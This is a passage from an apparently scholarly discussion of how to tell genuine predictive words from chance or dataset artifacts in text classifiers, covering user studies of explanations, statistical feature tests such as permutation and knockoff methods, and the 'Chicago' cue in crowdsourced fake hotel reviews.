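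These large preferences do not show that the explanations were sound, and the answers on satisfaction and understandability were so closely correlated (0.99) that they hardly count as separate findings. One published explanation lists as a warning sign that the reviewer bought the product for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday, treating this as a contradiction, although any parent of a daughter and a son could have written it. Participants could still find such an explanation clear and convincing, and their ratings would not show that the reason was a bad one.

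### Teaching people the cues of fake reviews

A harder test of an explanation is whether people make better decisions after reading it. Lai and colleagues used two kinds of tutorial to train participants to recognize fake hotel reviews, then tested them. One tutorial listed guidelines from earlier research, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones more detail about the hotel's layout and location. In the other, participants judged ten training reviews. After each judgment, they saw the correct label and the model's prediction, with the ten words most important to the model in colour.

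Every tutorial group was more accurate than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant for only two types of tutorial. No type was significantly better than another. Help during the test, such as coloured words in each new review, raised accuracy from about 60 per cent to above 70. People with a model's help still did considerably worse than the model alone.

After a tutorial, coloured words were enough to bring participants close to the best human results. But the colours showed which class each word favoured, so a participant could have done fairly well by checking whether there was more red or green, without understanding any of the words. Participants also did better with tutorials and explanations from a linear classifier based on single words than with those from BERT, although BERT was more accurate (90.9 against 86.3 per cent).

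Written reasons seem to help people more than the predictive words alone. Qu, Guo and Wang report an earlier experiment with 220 participants, some of whom read descriptions of the habits behind the predictive words while others saw only the words. Without live assistance, those who had read the descriptions detected fake reviews significantly better. This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, because a reason that was only pleasant to read should not have improved accuracy.

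Lai and colleagues also hoped that a tutorial would help people notice and correct spurious patterns in the model, but doing so could not have improved accuracy on their test. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, in which crowdworkers had written all the fakes. A cue that worked only because of how those workers wrote would also have worked in the test, so a participant who sensibly distrusted it would have lost accuracy.

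### When intuition overrides the model

Distrusting a model can be useful when the model is wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced in machine learning, to think aloud while deciding whether to follow a model. Half predicted incomes from tables of personal data. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five, and were shown predictions from a classifier that used single words.

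Each participant first judged 16 biographies alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction and an explanation. For eight biographies, the explanation was a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME. For the other eight, it was the two most similar biographies from the training data, each shown with the model's prediction and the correct profession. The researchers deliberately included many biographies that the model got wrong, so it was right for only 10 of the 16.

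Participants overrode the model because they already had a strong view of the answer, disagreed with the importance given to particular features, or saw signs that the prediction was unreliable. One participant doubted the prediction "professor" because the model had given weight to "university" but not to "adjunct". The table shows how often participants' final answers about the biographies were correct.

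| Model | Participant's first answer | With highlighted words | With similar biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 7 of 17 | 15 of 20 |
| wrong | wrong | 2 of 22 | 4 of 19 |
| right | right | 45 of 47 | 41 of 41 |
| right | wrong | 13 of 18 | 14 of 24 |

When shown highlighted words, people who had initially been right gave up the correct answer in 10 of the 17 cases where the model was wrong. In four of those ten cases, they followed the model even though they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

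The similar biographies misled people less often, probably because they showed where the model made mistakes. In 7 of the 15 cases where participants correctly kept their first answer, the model had misclassified both of the similar biographies. Qu and colleagues' example tool showed reviews with their ratings but not the classifier's predictions, so its users could not see such mistakes. Overall accuracy on the biographies was 60 per cent without help, 64 per cent with highlighted words and 71 per cent with similar biographies. The numbers are small, but examples had the same advantage in the income task.

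Intuition about features can also mislead people. In a few cases, participants who had agreed with a correct prediction changed their minds after seeing the highlighted words or feature weights, mainly because they disagreed with some detail. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2023) describes a similar mechanism, in which an explanation draws a person's attention to a feature that conflicts with their beliefs and away from other relevant features. A surprising but genuine feature such as "problems" is especially likely to have this effect.

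### Stories for words that mean nothing

"Tuesday", the accidental word found in five positive reviews and no negative ones, would look like a real sign of a positive review under all three tools. The pie chart and the sampled reviews would be entirely positive, and the pattern search could easily return a phrase like "arrived Tuesday, works great". A reader might then suggest that people who mention the day are pleased with a prompt delivery. If the five reviews had been negative, the same reader could have explained them by parcels that were due on Tuesday and came on Friday.

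Participants in the experiment by Qu and colleagues never had to judge such a word. Every word had passed the removal test, so the right answer was always "yes, this is strong evidence". A participant who gave that answer every time and copied the sentiment from the pie chart would have scored close to full marks. In a test with 20 genuine words and 20 accidental ones, the same strategy would wrongly accept all 20 accidental words.

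The other experiments leave the same gap. The eight people in the "Chicago" interviews saw words that had passed a significance test and had been among the most predictive in each of ten training runs. Schuff and colleagues did use meaningless highlights, but they asked how important each word was to the model, not whether it should have been important. Chen, Liao and colleagues tested whether people could catch wrong predictions, but a prediction can be wrong even when all the features it is based on are genuine.

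In their 20 Newsgroups experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers delete suspicious words. They also asked people to choose between two classifiers, one of which had higher test accuracy but would not generalize well. According to *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), they concluded that explanations help people decide which classifier to trust, whatever the test accuracy. The participants handled these dataset artifacts well, but the case was easy because intuition is a good guide to topics. They also judged whole classifiers or deleted words in bulk, and an overall improvement does not show how many useful words they deleted along with the bad ones.

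A direct test would show people a mix of genuine words, accidental words and dataset artifacts, and count how often they reject the genuine words and how often they accept the others. A researcher could easily get accidental words by randomly shuffling the labels of a training set and training a classifier on the result, because any word with a large weight would then have it by chance.

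## Statistical tests for a single feature

People can think of a reason why almost any word would predict a class, so an analyst should first check whether there is an association to explain. The simplest check is to calculate how often chance alone would split the word between the classes at least as unevenly as observed.

### From a count table to a p-value

Suppose a training set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and 12 of them contain a certain word.

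| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| contains the word | 11 | 1 |
| does not contain it | 989 | 999 |

A binomial test treats the 12 reviews as tosses of a fair coin. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 12 have eleven positives and one has twelve. As many lean equally far towards the negative class, so

p = 2 × (12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.006

This two-sided p-value is the probability that an uninformative word would be split at least this unevenly, in either direction. Fisher's exact test uses all four counts. It holds the row and column totals fixed and calculates what fraction of the ways to place the 12 occurrences are at least as uneven. The two tests give nearly the same p-value here (0.0062 and 0.0063), but they differ more in small datasets. With 16 positive and 16 negative texts, a word in five positive texts and no negative ones has a p-value of 0.043 under Fisher's test and 0.063 under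 the binomial test.

The binomial test's null probability has to match the balance of the classes. If 80 per cent of reviews were positive, an uninformative word that appeared in 12 reviews would appear in at least 11 positive ones 27 per cent of the time. Both tests also assume that the texts are independent, so several reviews by one customer should count as one.

A p-value of 0.006 would be good evidence that a word is predictive if the analyst had picked the word in advance. But among 10,000 uninformative words that each occur in 12 reviews, about 63 would be split at least as unevenly between the classes by chance.

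### Correcting for thousands of words

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit the probability of even one chance finding. With 10,000 words and a level of 0.05, a word is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.000005. The p-value of the word with 11 positive reviews out of 12 is more than 1,000 times that limit.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of chance findings among all the words declared significant. *A Feature Selection Method that Controls the False Discovery Rate* (2022) describes it as one of the most widely used methods, especially in genomics. It works as follows:

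1. Sort the p-values of all m words from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a tolerable false discovery rate q, and compare the k-th smallest p-value with k × q / m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within that limit, and declare the first k words significant.

With 10,000 words and q = 0.10, the word with 11 out of 12 passes if at least 635 words have p-values as small as its own. We would expect about 63 of them, or a tenth, by chance. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but it is hard to check whether words that share thousands of texts meet that condition.

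Under either correction, a word can be too rare to pass. In a balanced dataset, the smallest possible p-value for a word in k texts is 2 × (1/2)^k, which occurs when all k texts are in the same class. This is 0.0000076 for 18 texts and 0.0000038 for 19, so a word in fewer than 19 texts cannot pass the Bonferroni test, however informative it is. Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict. If 200 words pass with q = 0.10, the limit is 0.002, and a word in only ten texts can pass.

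Words just above the minimum usually fail too. Suppose a word has a real link to praise, so that 80 per cent of all reviews with the word are positive, and the training set has 20 reviews containing it. The word passes the Bonferroni test only if all 20 are positive, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. Failing the test therefore does not show that a rare word is an artifact, since a real pattern of the same frequency would probably fail.

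Dropping rare words before testing makes the multiple-testing correction less severe for the remaining words. This is legitimate if the analyst chooses which words to drop by their total counts, without looking at the labels. In *Quantitative Analysis of Narrative Reports of Psychedelic Drugs* (2012), 15,994 of the 22,440 different words occurred in fewer than five of the 1,000 reports. In a comparison of two equal classes, a word that occurs in four texts can't have a p-value below 0.125, so there is no point in testing it.

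The number of occurrences a word needs to reach significance depends on the balance of the classes. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, looked for artifacts in about 5,000 statements of everyday knowledge that experts had marked as plausible or implausible. They applied the z-test of Gardner and colleagues to 3,852 words, at a level of 0.01 with Bonferroni correction, and flagged 83. They ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times, reasoning that these could not be significant. But only about 22 per cent of the statements were plausible, so the probability of a word occurring nine times, all in plausible statements, would have been about one in a million, which is below the corrected limit. A word that occurred only in implausible statements would have needed more than 50 occurrences to fall below it.

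### Discovery on one part, confirmation on another

An analyst who picks the 50 most one-sided words from 10,000 uninformative ones, each in 12 texts, will typically find that all 50 have p-values of 0.006 or less. Correcting for 50 tests does not help much, because the selection already used the labels. Correcting for all 10,000 would work, but the true number of tests is often unclear, because the analyst may also have tried phrases, merged spellings and dropped categories after looking at the results.

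Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, discuss this problem in social science, where researchers often use the same texts to develop categories and to measure effects. They consider text especially risky because researchers can code it in many ways and because people can easily justify a pattern afterwards, even if it is only noise. Close reading is therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

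Their remedy is to split the texts at random before any analysis, including preprocessing. Researchers explore the first part freely, then fix their categories and tests and run those tests once on the second part. If each uninformative word occurs in 12 texts of each half, only about 2 of the 50 words chosen from the first half will have a p-value below 0.05 in the second. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, the chance that any of them is significant is about 2 per cent.

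Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step. To remain significant after that correction, a word that occurs in only one class must appear in 11 texts of the second half, or about 22 texts overall, compared with 19 when all 10,000 words are tested on the undivided data. Splitting therefore doesn't make rare words easier to confirm, but it lets the analyst explore the first half freely and gives an estimate of the word's odds ratio that the selection has not inflated.

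Egami and colleagues suggest splitting the data into equal halves by default, but other splits can be better. In the 2018 preprint of their paper, *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, they analysed 113,424 complaints to a US consumer finance agency and used only a tenth for discovery, because that was already plenty of text.

The preprint also describes a survey experiment that the researchers had to repeat because they could use the second part of the data only once. In the experiment, 1,000 people explained what the government should do with a man convicted of entering the United States illegally. The researchers found and labelled topics in half of the answers, then applied them to the other half, where some labels turned out to be wrong. Correcting the labels at that point would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with another 1,000 people.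 This time, two researchers labelled the topics independently before opening the second half.

Researchers who want a single estimate can swap the halves and average the two results, as *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) does. Averaging is harder with a list of words, because each half may produce a different list. Whatever the design, all texts by one author should go in the same part. Otherwise, one prolific reviewer's habit can appear in both halves and be mistaken for a confirmed pattern.

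### Stability across folds

A common alternative is to check whether a word remains important across the folds of a cross-validation. With ten folds, the researcher divides the texts into ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each on a different nine of the parts. Qu, Guo and Wang did this with 1,600 hotel reviews. They listed the 25 most predictive words for each class in each run and kept those that appeared in all ten lists, which left 16 words for genuine reviews and 14 for fake ones.

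Ten such runs are much weaker evidence than ten independent samples, because any two training sets share eight of the ten parts. That is eight ninths of their texts, or 1,280 of 1,440 reviews in the hotel study. If the five positive reviews that contain "Tuesday" fall in five different parts, every training set contains at least four of them, so the chance association recurs in all ten runs. The requirement mostly removes words that were close to the cutoff for the list.

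### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, use training sets that overlap much less:

1. Draw a random half of the texts.
2. Run a selection method on it, such as a regression with an L1 penalty, and record the first q words to enter the model as the penalty weakens.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the words selected in at least a share π of the runs, where π is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

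If there are p candidate words, the expected number of uninformative words among those kept is at most

q² / [(2π − 1) × p]

With 10,000 words and π = 0.9, recording 89 words per run keeps this limit just below 1.

Suppose the penalty excludes any word that occurs in fewer than four texts, even if they are all positive. "Tuesday" can then be selected only if at least four of its five reviews fall in the random half, which happens 19 per cent of the time, far less than the required share. An informative word that occurs in only five reviews would fail for the same reason.

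Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data about vitamin production in a bacterium, with 4,088 genes and 115 samples. They shuffled the measurements of all but six genes across the samples, which made the shuffled genes uninformative. An L1 model tuned by cross-validation included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the top four genes were all unshuffled, and when they also varied the penalties at random, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

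The limit on false selections assumes that uninformative features are interchangeable, so that each is equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that this assumption is stronger than they would like, although the limit held up well in their tests on real data. Raw word counts violate this assumption because an L1 penalty selects common words by accident more often than rare ones. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) offers a guarantee that doesn't require separating signal from noise. It limits the expected number of selected features that had a low probability of being selected.

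Stability selection can also be too strict. *Integrated path stability selection* (Melikechi and Miller, 2024) points out that it often selects very few features because the original limit greatly overestimates the number of false ones, and derives a much tighter limit. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) identifies a separate problem with highly correlated features. If "battery" and "charge" are nearly interchangeable, each may be selected in half of the runs, so neither reaches 60 per cent. As a partial remedy, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one word of such a group is selected.

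The closest application to text uses bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement and are as large as the original dataset. Bach (2008) showed in *Bolasso* that keeping only the features an L1 regression selects in every bootstrap sample leads to the correct set as the data grow. Lampos and Cristianini (2012), in *Nowcasting Events from the Social Web with Statistical Learning*, estimated rainfall and flu rates from the words in tweets, keeping words that were selected in a large enough share of the samples. They tried 21 thresholds, from 50 to 100 per cent, and chose the one that gave the best predictions on separate validation data. This is sensible for forecasting, but it does not limit the number of words selected by chance.

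The study of drug reports shows how unstable a list of selected words can be. Its procedure selected 110 word stems. Half of them reappeared in at least 77 per cent of 200 bootstrap runs, but a quarter reappeared in no more than 53 per cent.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures directly what chance can produce in a particular dataset:

1. Shuffle the labels among the texts.
2. Compute a statistic for every word, such as the z-score of its odds ratio, and record the largest value.
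3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Accept a word if its value with the real labels is greater than the largest value in at least 95 per cent of the shuffles.

If no word is related to the labels, the probability of accepting at least one is about 5 per cent. Shuffling the labels leaves the texts intact, so the test accounts for words that tend to occur together and is usually less strict than the Bonferroni correction. If customers wrote several reviews each, the analyst should shuffle labels by customer instead of by review.

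Miratrix and Ackerman (2015), in *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora*, applied this idea to nearly 50,000 reports of serious workplace accidents. Their method summarizes a type of accident by the phrases that an L1-penalized model selects. After each shuffle of the labels, they found the penalty needed to remove every phrase. If removing every phrase takes a stronger penalty with the real labels than with almost all the shuffled ones, the text is related to the labels. With a weak penalty, the model can select odd phrases. "Lion" became a predictor of disease because one report, about a mountain lion that had died with plague, used the word eight times.

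They stress that this tests the whole list and does not show that any particular phrase is significant. In their comparisons with other methods, they also used only ten shuffles and took the highest penalty, which data without any signal would exceed about one time in eleven. They suggest hiding the real list among lists made from shuffled labels to see whether people can pick it out, though this too would not show whether people can judge a single word.

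Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the label and every word at once, so the test can't show whether one word adds information that the others don't provide.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs address that question by giving each word an artificial competitor. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) defines a feature as unimportant if it provides no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. By this definition, a suppressor such as "policy" in the refund example is important, even though its count table, with 20 texts in each class, has a p-value of 1. The procedure has four steps:

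1. For each word, generate a fake feature, called its knockoff, without using the labels. Swapping a word with its knockoff must leave the statistical relationships among all the features unchanged.
2. Train a model on the words and knockoffs together, treating both alike.
3. Compute W for each word, its importance in the model minus that of its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest threshold t that satisfies the condition below, and select every word with W of at least t.

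(1 + number of words with W ≤ −t) / (number of words with W ≥ t) ≤ q

An unimportant word is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of words that score at least t below their knockoffs is an estimate of how many unimportant words score at least t above theirs. If 60 words score at least t above their knockoffs and 5 score at least t below, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 5)/60, or 0.10. With valid knockoffs, the true rate is at most the target q, whatever model the analyst uses. Because the numerator is always at least 1, a filter with q = 0.10 selects either at least ten words or none.

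Generating valid knockoffs for text is difficult. The original method, in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), applies to linear models with more observations than features, and its basic form needs at least twice as many observations as features. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would need at least 20,000 texts. A later version, model-X, removes this requirement, but the analyst must know or estimate how all the features vary together. *Auto-Encoding Knockoff Generator for FDR Controlled Variable Selection* (2018) notes that few methods for generating model-X knockoffs existed at the time. Word counts are hard to imitate because most are zero and the rest depend on topic, grammar and fixed phrases.

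*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) applies knockoffs to text and avoids the problem by testing whole documents. It creates a knockoff of each text by rewriting it, then compares the two versions to decide whether a person wrote the original. The guarantee limits the share of AI-generated texts among those classified as human, so it does not apply to individual words.

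### Removing a word and retraining

A simpler way to measure what a word adds is to train the classifier with and without it, then compare the two versions on held-out texts. A paired test uses only the texts on which the two versions disagree. If removing the word turns six correct predictions into errors and corrects none, the two-sided p-value is 0.03. With five new errors, it is 0.06. After a Bonferroni correction for 400 candidate words, significance at the 0.05 level requires at least 14 new errors, again with none corrected. Comparing the predicted probabilities is more sensitive, because a word can improve a prediction without changing the predicted class.

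A word that passes is useful to the model, but an informative word can fail if another word carries the same information. Suppose that "battery" and "charge" always occur together, in 300 of 1,000 negative reviews and 100 of 1,000 positive ones, and that the model uses no other words. Its average penalty per review is 0.661. If the analyst removes either word and retrains the model, the other takes over its weight and the penalty stays the same. Removing both raises the penalty to 0.693, the value for guessing. Knockoffs have the same problem, because neither word adds information once the other is known.

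The analyst can reduce this problem by removing related words together, but must then decide which words are related, and a topic may involve dozens of words that each matter little alone. Counting how often each word occurs in each class avoids this problem, so a word with a strong imbalance between classes but no effect when removed is probably redundant rather than accidental.

### Where Wald tests mislead

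Statistical software usually reports a Wald test for each weight in a logistic regression. The test divides the weight by its standard error, and a result above about 2 or below about −2 counts as significant. It works well for common words in models with few features, but many text classifiers use rare words or have many features.

The Wald test can fail badly for the most one-sided words. Suppose a word occurs in 30 of 1,000 positive reviews and in no negative ones. The binomial p-value is about two in a billion. Because the word occurs in only one class (separation), its weight is finite only with Firth's correction, which makes it 4.1 with a standard error of 1.4. The Wald test then gives a p-value of about 0.004, which would no longer be significant after correcting for even 20 words. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the word, gives a p-value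 below one in a billion.

Correlated words are another problem. If "battery" and "charge" nearly always occur together, it is hard to tell from the data how to divide the weight between them. Both standard errors are large, so both words can look insignificant even though the pair is clearly informative. The usual standard errors also do not account for the shrinkage caused by regularization.

Qu, Guo and Wang report that all the words they selected passed a Wald test. But each of their training sets had only 1,440 reviews, and the vocabulary was probably larger than that, in which case an unpenalized model has no usable standard errors. The meaning of the result therefore depends on how they computed the test, which the paper does not explain. They also selected the words because they had large weights in the same data, so an ordinary significance level would be too lenient. The words may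 well be informative, but the Wald test adds little evidence that they are.

### Artifacts that pass every test

In the newsgroup data, the association between "posting" and the class label would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. The header lines that contain the word appear in both parts of a random split, and in every fold and half-sample. Shuffled labels would almost never produce such an imbalance. "Posting" might fail a knockoff or removal test, but only because "host" and "nntp" identify the same headers. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the suspicious words together, accuracy on held-out posts fell, which in a removal test would be evidence that the words are useful.

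All these procedures test whether an association would recur in other texts collected the same way. An association created by the collection method will also recur, just as the patterns found by UNMASK remained significant on a validation split. To tell such an artifact from a genuine pattern, the analyst has to change something that resampling leaves fixed, such as the website, the instructions or the people who wrote the texts.

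## Testing an explanation on new data: "Chicago" in fake hotel reviews

Researchers have made part of this change for "Chicago", a word that predicts fake reviews of Chicago hotels. They found this pattern in one dataset, proposed an explanation, and tested it on reviews of hotels in three other cities. The hotels and cities were new, but the researchers probably obtained the fake reviews in the same way.

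### Collecting genuine and fake reviews

Reliably labeled fake reviews are hard to find because people can't recognize fakes by reading them. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) therefore commissioned their own. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, they paid 400 people one dollar each to write a positive review of one of 20 popular hotels in the Chicago area. They showed each writer the hotel's name and website, and asked them to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a fake customer review for a travel site.

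For the genuine reviews, the researchers started with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They dropped reviews with fewer than five stars and the few that were very short or not in English. They also dropped 1,607 by first-time reviewers, who they thought were more likely to be fraudulent. From the remaining 2,124 they chose 20 per hotel, matching the lengths of the fakes. *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) added negative reviews using a similar approach, bringing the collection to 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews.

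Some of the TripAdvisor reviews could themselves be fake. According to Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit*, the team therefore repeated the analysis with reviews from Hotels.com, which accepts reviews only from people who booked through the site. This reduces the risk of hidden fakes, but the analysis still compares a site's customers with paid crowdworkers.

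The collection is still a standard dataset. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026) calls the 2011 study fundamental but wrongly describes the people who wrote the fake reviews as experts.

### What the classifiers learned

A linear classifier trained on single words classified 88.4 per cent of the 800 positive reviews correctly, and adding word pairs raised this to 89.6 per cent. Three students each judged 160 of the reviews and got 53 to 62 per cent right. Ott and colleagues always tested the classifier on hotels that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about particular hotels. But all the hotels were in or near Chicago. On the full collection, Lai and colleagues found that BERT scored 90.9 per cent and a linear model 86.3 per cent, a difference of 15 reviews in a test set of 320.

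In Ott and colleagues' best model, "chicago" had the largest weight of any feature for fake reviews, followed by "my". "Luxury", "vacation" and "husband" were also near the top. The strongest features for genuine reviews included "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small". The researchers connect this contrast to reality monitoring, the theory that memories of real events contain more sensory and spatial detail than memories of imagined ones.

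Two other results contradicted earlier psychological research on lying. Psychologists had found that liars use more negative emotion words, but these fake reviews contained fewer of them than the genuine reviews, and more positive ones. Ott and colleagues attribute this to the task, since the writers had to praise the hotel. Psychologists had also found that liars say "I" less often, supposedly to distance themselves from the lie, yet "I" and "my" were among the best signs of a fake. Ott and colleagues speculate that the writers stressed their own presence to seem credible. They conclude that no universal set of words gives liars away, and that the liar's situation and motive matter.

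If instructions to praise a hotel can reverse the usual link between lying and negative words, other features of the task may have shaped other cues. The list of cues for genuine reviews includes the dash, both parentheses and the dollar sign, which have no obvious connection with remembering a hotel room. They could just as well reflect the habits of people who post regularly on TripAdvisor.

### Why a fake review might name the city

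Lai and colleagues explain the weight of "Chicago" by saying that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. For example, they might write "a wonderful time in Chicago" where a real guest could mention the walk to a particular museum. The explanation is plausible and fits the spatial words on the other side of the list, but Lai and colleagues don't test it.

Two reviews of the same hotel, which Ott and colleagues print as an illustration, suggest other reasons. The genuine review calls the hotel "The James" and never names the city, while the fake one contains "Chicago" three times, twice as part of the hotel's name ("the James Chicago Hotel"). The writer of the fake review may have copied the name from the task. A TripAdvisor member has little need to repeat the hotel's name or location, because the page they post to already gives both. The crowdworkers were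 also pretending to be marketing employees, who might want to get the full name into the text.

Two reviews prove nothing about the other 1,598, but they show that "Chicago" could be more common in the fakes for several reasons. These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if a real guest wrote a review under the crowdworkers' conditions.

### Proposing explanations and scoring them

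Qu, Guo and Wang, in a paper first posted in November 2025 and later revised, turned the search for such reasons into a procedure that they call "conjecture-then-validate". It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with the 30 words that were among the most predictive in all ten folds of the Chicago reviews.
2. Ask a language model what habit of genuine or deceptive reviewers might lie behind each word. For "Chicago", the proposed habit was that fake reviews drop the names of hotels and cities.
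3. Treat each proposed habit as a feature and score reviews on it.
4. Test whether these scores help to separate fake reviews from genuine ones, first on the Chicago reviews and then on reviews of hotels elsewhere.

The procedure improves on asking people what they think a word means, because it can show that a proposed habit isn't real. If fake reviews did not mention more names than genuine ones, the feature would be useless, however convincing it sounded.

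In the first test, language models classified the Chicago reviews with the proposed habits included in their instructions. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The gain was small, and the words had come from these same reviews, so even a habit that existed only in this sample could have contributed to it.

The second test, again on the Chicago reviews, compared three ways of arriving at the habits. The classifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic.

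| Source of the proposed habits | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model's prior knowledge | 59.9% | 0.611 | 0.543 | 0.575 |
| a sample of reviews | 62.7% | 0.686 | 0.468 | 0.556 |
| predictive words | 69.6% | 0.753 | 0.584 | 0.658 |

Precision is the share of reviews labelled fake that were fake, and recall is the share of fake reviews that the model caught. The habits derived from predictive words did clearly best, with about 111 more of the 1,600 reviews labelled correctly than with the habits derived from sampled reviews. Qu, Guo and Wang suggest that the words condense what a classifier learned from many reviews into hints that the language model would not find alone.

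This seems right, but the comparison is uneven. The word list drew on the labels of all 1,600 reviews, including those Haiku then classified, while a prompt with sampled reviews could draw on only a few. Puzzling words are therefore useful for developing explanations, at least within this dataset. Even with the best set of habits, Haiku scored far below the 86.3 per cent that a simple linear model reached on held-out reviews from the same collection. Part of this gap exists because Haiku was not trained on the labels, but turning the words into general descriptions probably also lost some of their information.

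### Three more cities

The third test is the most important because it used new reviews. Qu, Guo and Wang trained logistic regressions on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. One regression used single words, one used the scores for the proposed habits, and one used both.

| Features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
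| words | 74.0% | 0.836 | 0.596 | 0.696 |
| proposed habits | 71.7% | 0.669 | 0.858 | 0.752 |
| both | 77.9% | 0.860 | 0.667 | 0.751 |

The habits gave a higher F1 than the words but lower accuracy. Converting the percentages back into counts shows why. The counts fit a test set of 240 fake and 240 genuine reviews.

| Features | Fakes caught, of 240 | Genuine reviews wrongly labelled fake, of 240 | All correct, of 480 |
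|---|---|---|---|
| words | 143 | 28 | 355 |
| proposed habits | 206 | 102 | 344 |
| both | 160 | 26 | 374 |

The classifier based on habits labelled 308 of the 480 reviews fake, while the one based on words labelled only 171. F1 doesn't count genuine reviews that are labelled correctly, so it tends to be higher for classifiers that label more reviews fake. Labelling all 480 fake would give an F1 of 0.667, not far below the word classifier's 0.696. The habit classifier's higher F1 is therefore poor evidence that habits transfer better than words. Moving the word classifier's cutoff so that it labelled more reviews fake might have closed much of the gap.

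The difference in accuracy is not informative either. It amounts to 11 reviews, and the two classifiers must have disagreed on at least 137, so a paired test on those disagreements would give a z-score below 1.

Adding the habits to the words caught 17 more fakes than the words alone and wrongly flagged two fewer real reviews, so the gain does not come from a shifted cutoff. The 19 extra correct answers are statistically significant at the 0.05 level if the two classifiers disagreed on 93 or fewer reviews, which seems likely because they share all their word features.

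Part of the gain may simply come from city names. A classifier trained in Chicago puts its largest weight on "Chicago", which hardly ever occurs in reviews of Houston hotels, but fake reviews there also tend to name the city. Qu, Guo and Wang report that city names were among the strongest predictors of fake reviews in the three other cities too. Even without a language model, an ordinary word classifier could use this cue in any city if every city name were replaced with the same placeholder before training. That classifier would be a fairer baseline for the explanations.

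Still, the link between "Chicago" and fake reviews was not an accident of the training sample, because the names of other cities show the same pattern. For the same reason, it cannot be a peculiarity of Chicago, such as a local convention for naming hotels.

### Another reading of the same results

In the original dataset, the fake and genuine reviews differ in much more than honesty.

| | Fake reviews | Genuine reviews |
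|---|---|---|
| writer | crowdworker in the United States | TripAdvisor member with earlier reviews |
| place of writing | form with the hotel's name and website | review site |
| purpose | please an imaginary boss in marketing | share an opinion |
| reward | one dollar | none |
| stay at the hotel | imagined | probably real |

A classifier can use a cue from any of these rows, but the proposed explanation of "Chicago" concerns only the last row. The rival explanation is that the word marks reviews written for this particular task, which would make the association a dataset artifact.

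Transfer to other cities can't decide between the two readings if real and fake reviews differ there in the same ways as in the Chicago data, and they probably do. The three-city collection goes back to *Identifying Manipulated Offerings on Review Portals* (Li, Ott and Cardie, 2013). Two of these researchers had worked on the Chicago data, and crowdworkers again wrote the fakes. If the new writers were also given a hotel's name and told to praise it, "Houston" would predict fakes for the same reason as "Chicago", whatever that reason is. In the inference datasets, likewise, sentences from people and from GPT-4 shared clues because both followed the same instructions.

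Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, trained a word-based classifier on reviews of Chicago hotels and tested it on reviews further removed from the original hotels. It was right for 79.9 per cent of New York hotel reviews and 78.5 per cent of Chicago restaurant reviews, but only 55.0 per cent of reviews of doctors. Crowdworkers had written the fakes in all three cases, so the classifier should have done better on doctors if it had simply learned to recognize crowdworkers. It had learned how crowdworkers and customers write about places to stay and eat, which is compatible with either reading.

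### Fakes by people who know the hotel

In the same study, the researchers also collected fakes from insiders, which provide a better way to distinguish between the rows of the table. Fourteen employees of seven hotels each wrote ten positive reviews of their own hotel and ten negative reviews of its biggest local competitor. A classifier distinguished the employees' fakes from the crowdworkers' with 76.2 per cent accuracy, nearly as high as its 79.9 per cent accuracy in distinguishing them from real customers' reviews. Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing individual styles, since each employee wrote 20 reviews.

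The employees' fake positive reviews were full of spatial detail, like the customers' genuine reviews. They also contained more nouns and adjectives than the genuine reviews, contrary to earlier research on deceptive writing. The same employees' fake negative reviews of a competitor's hotel lacked that spatial detail.

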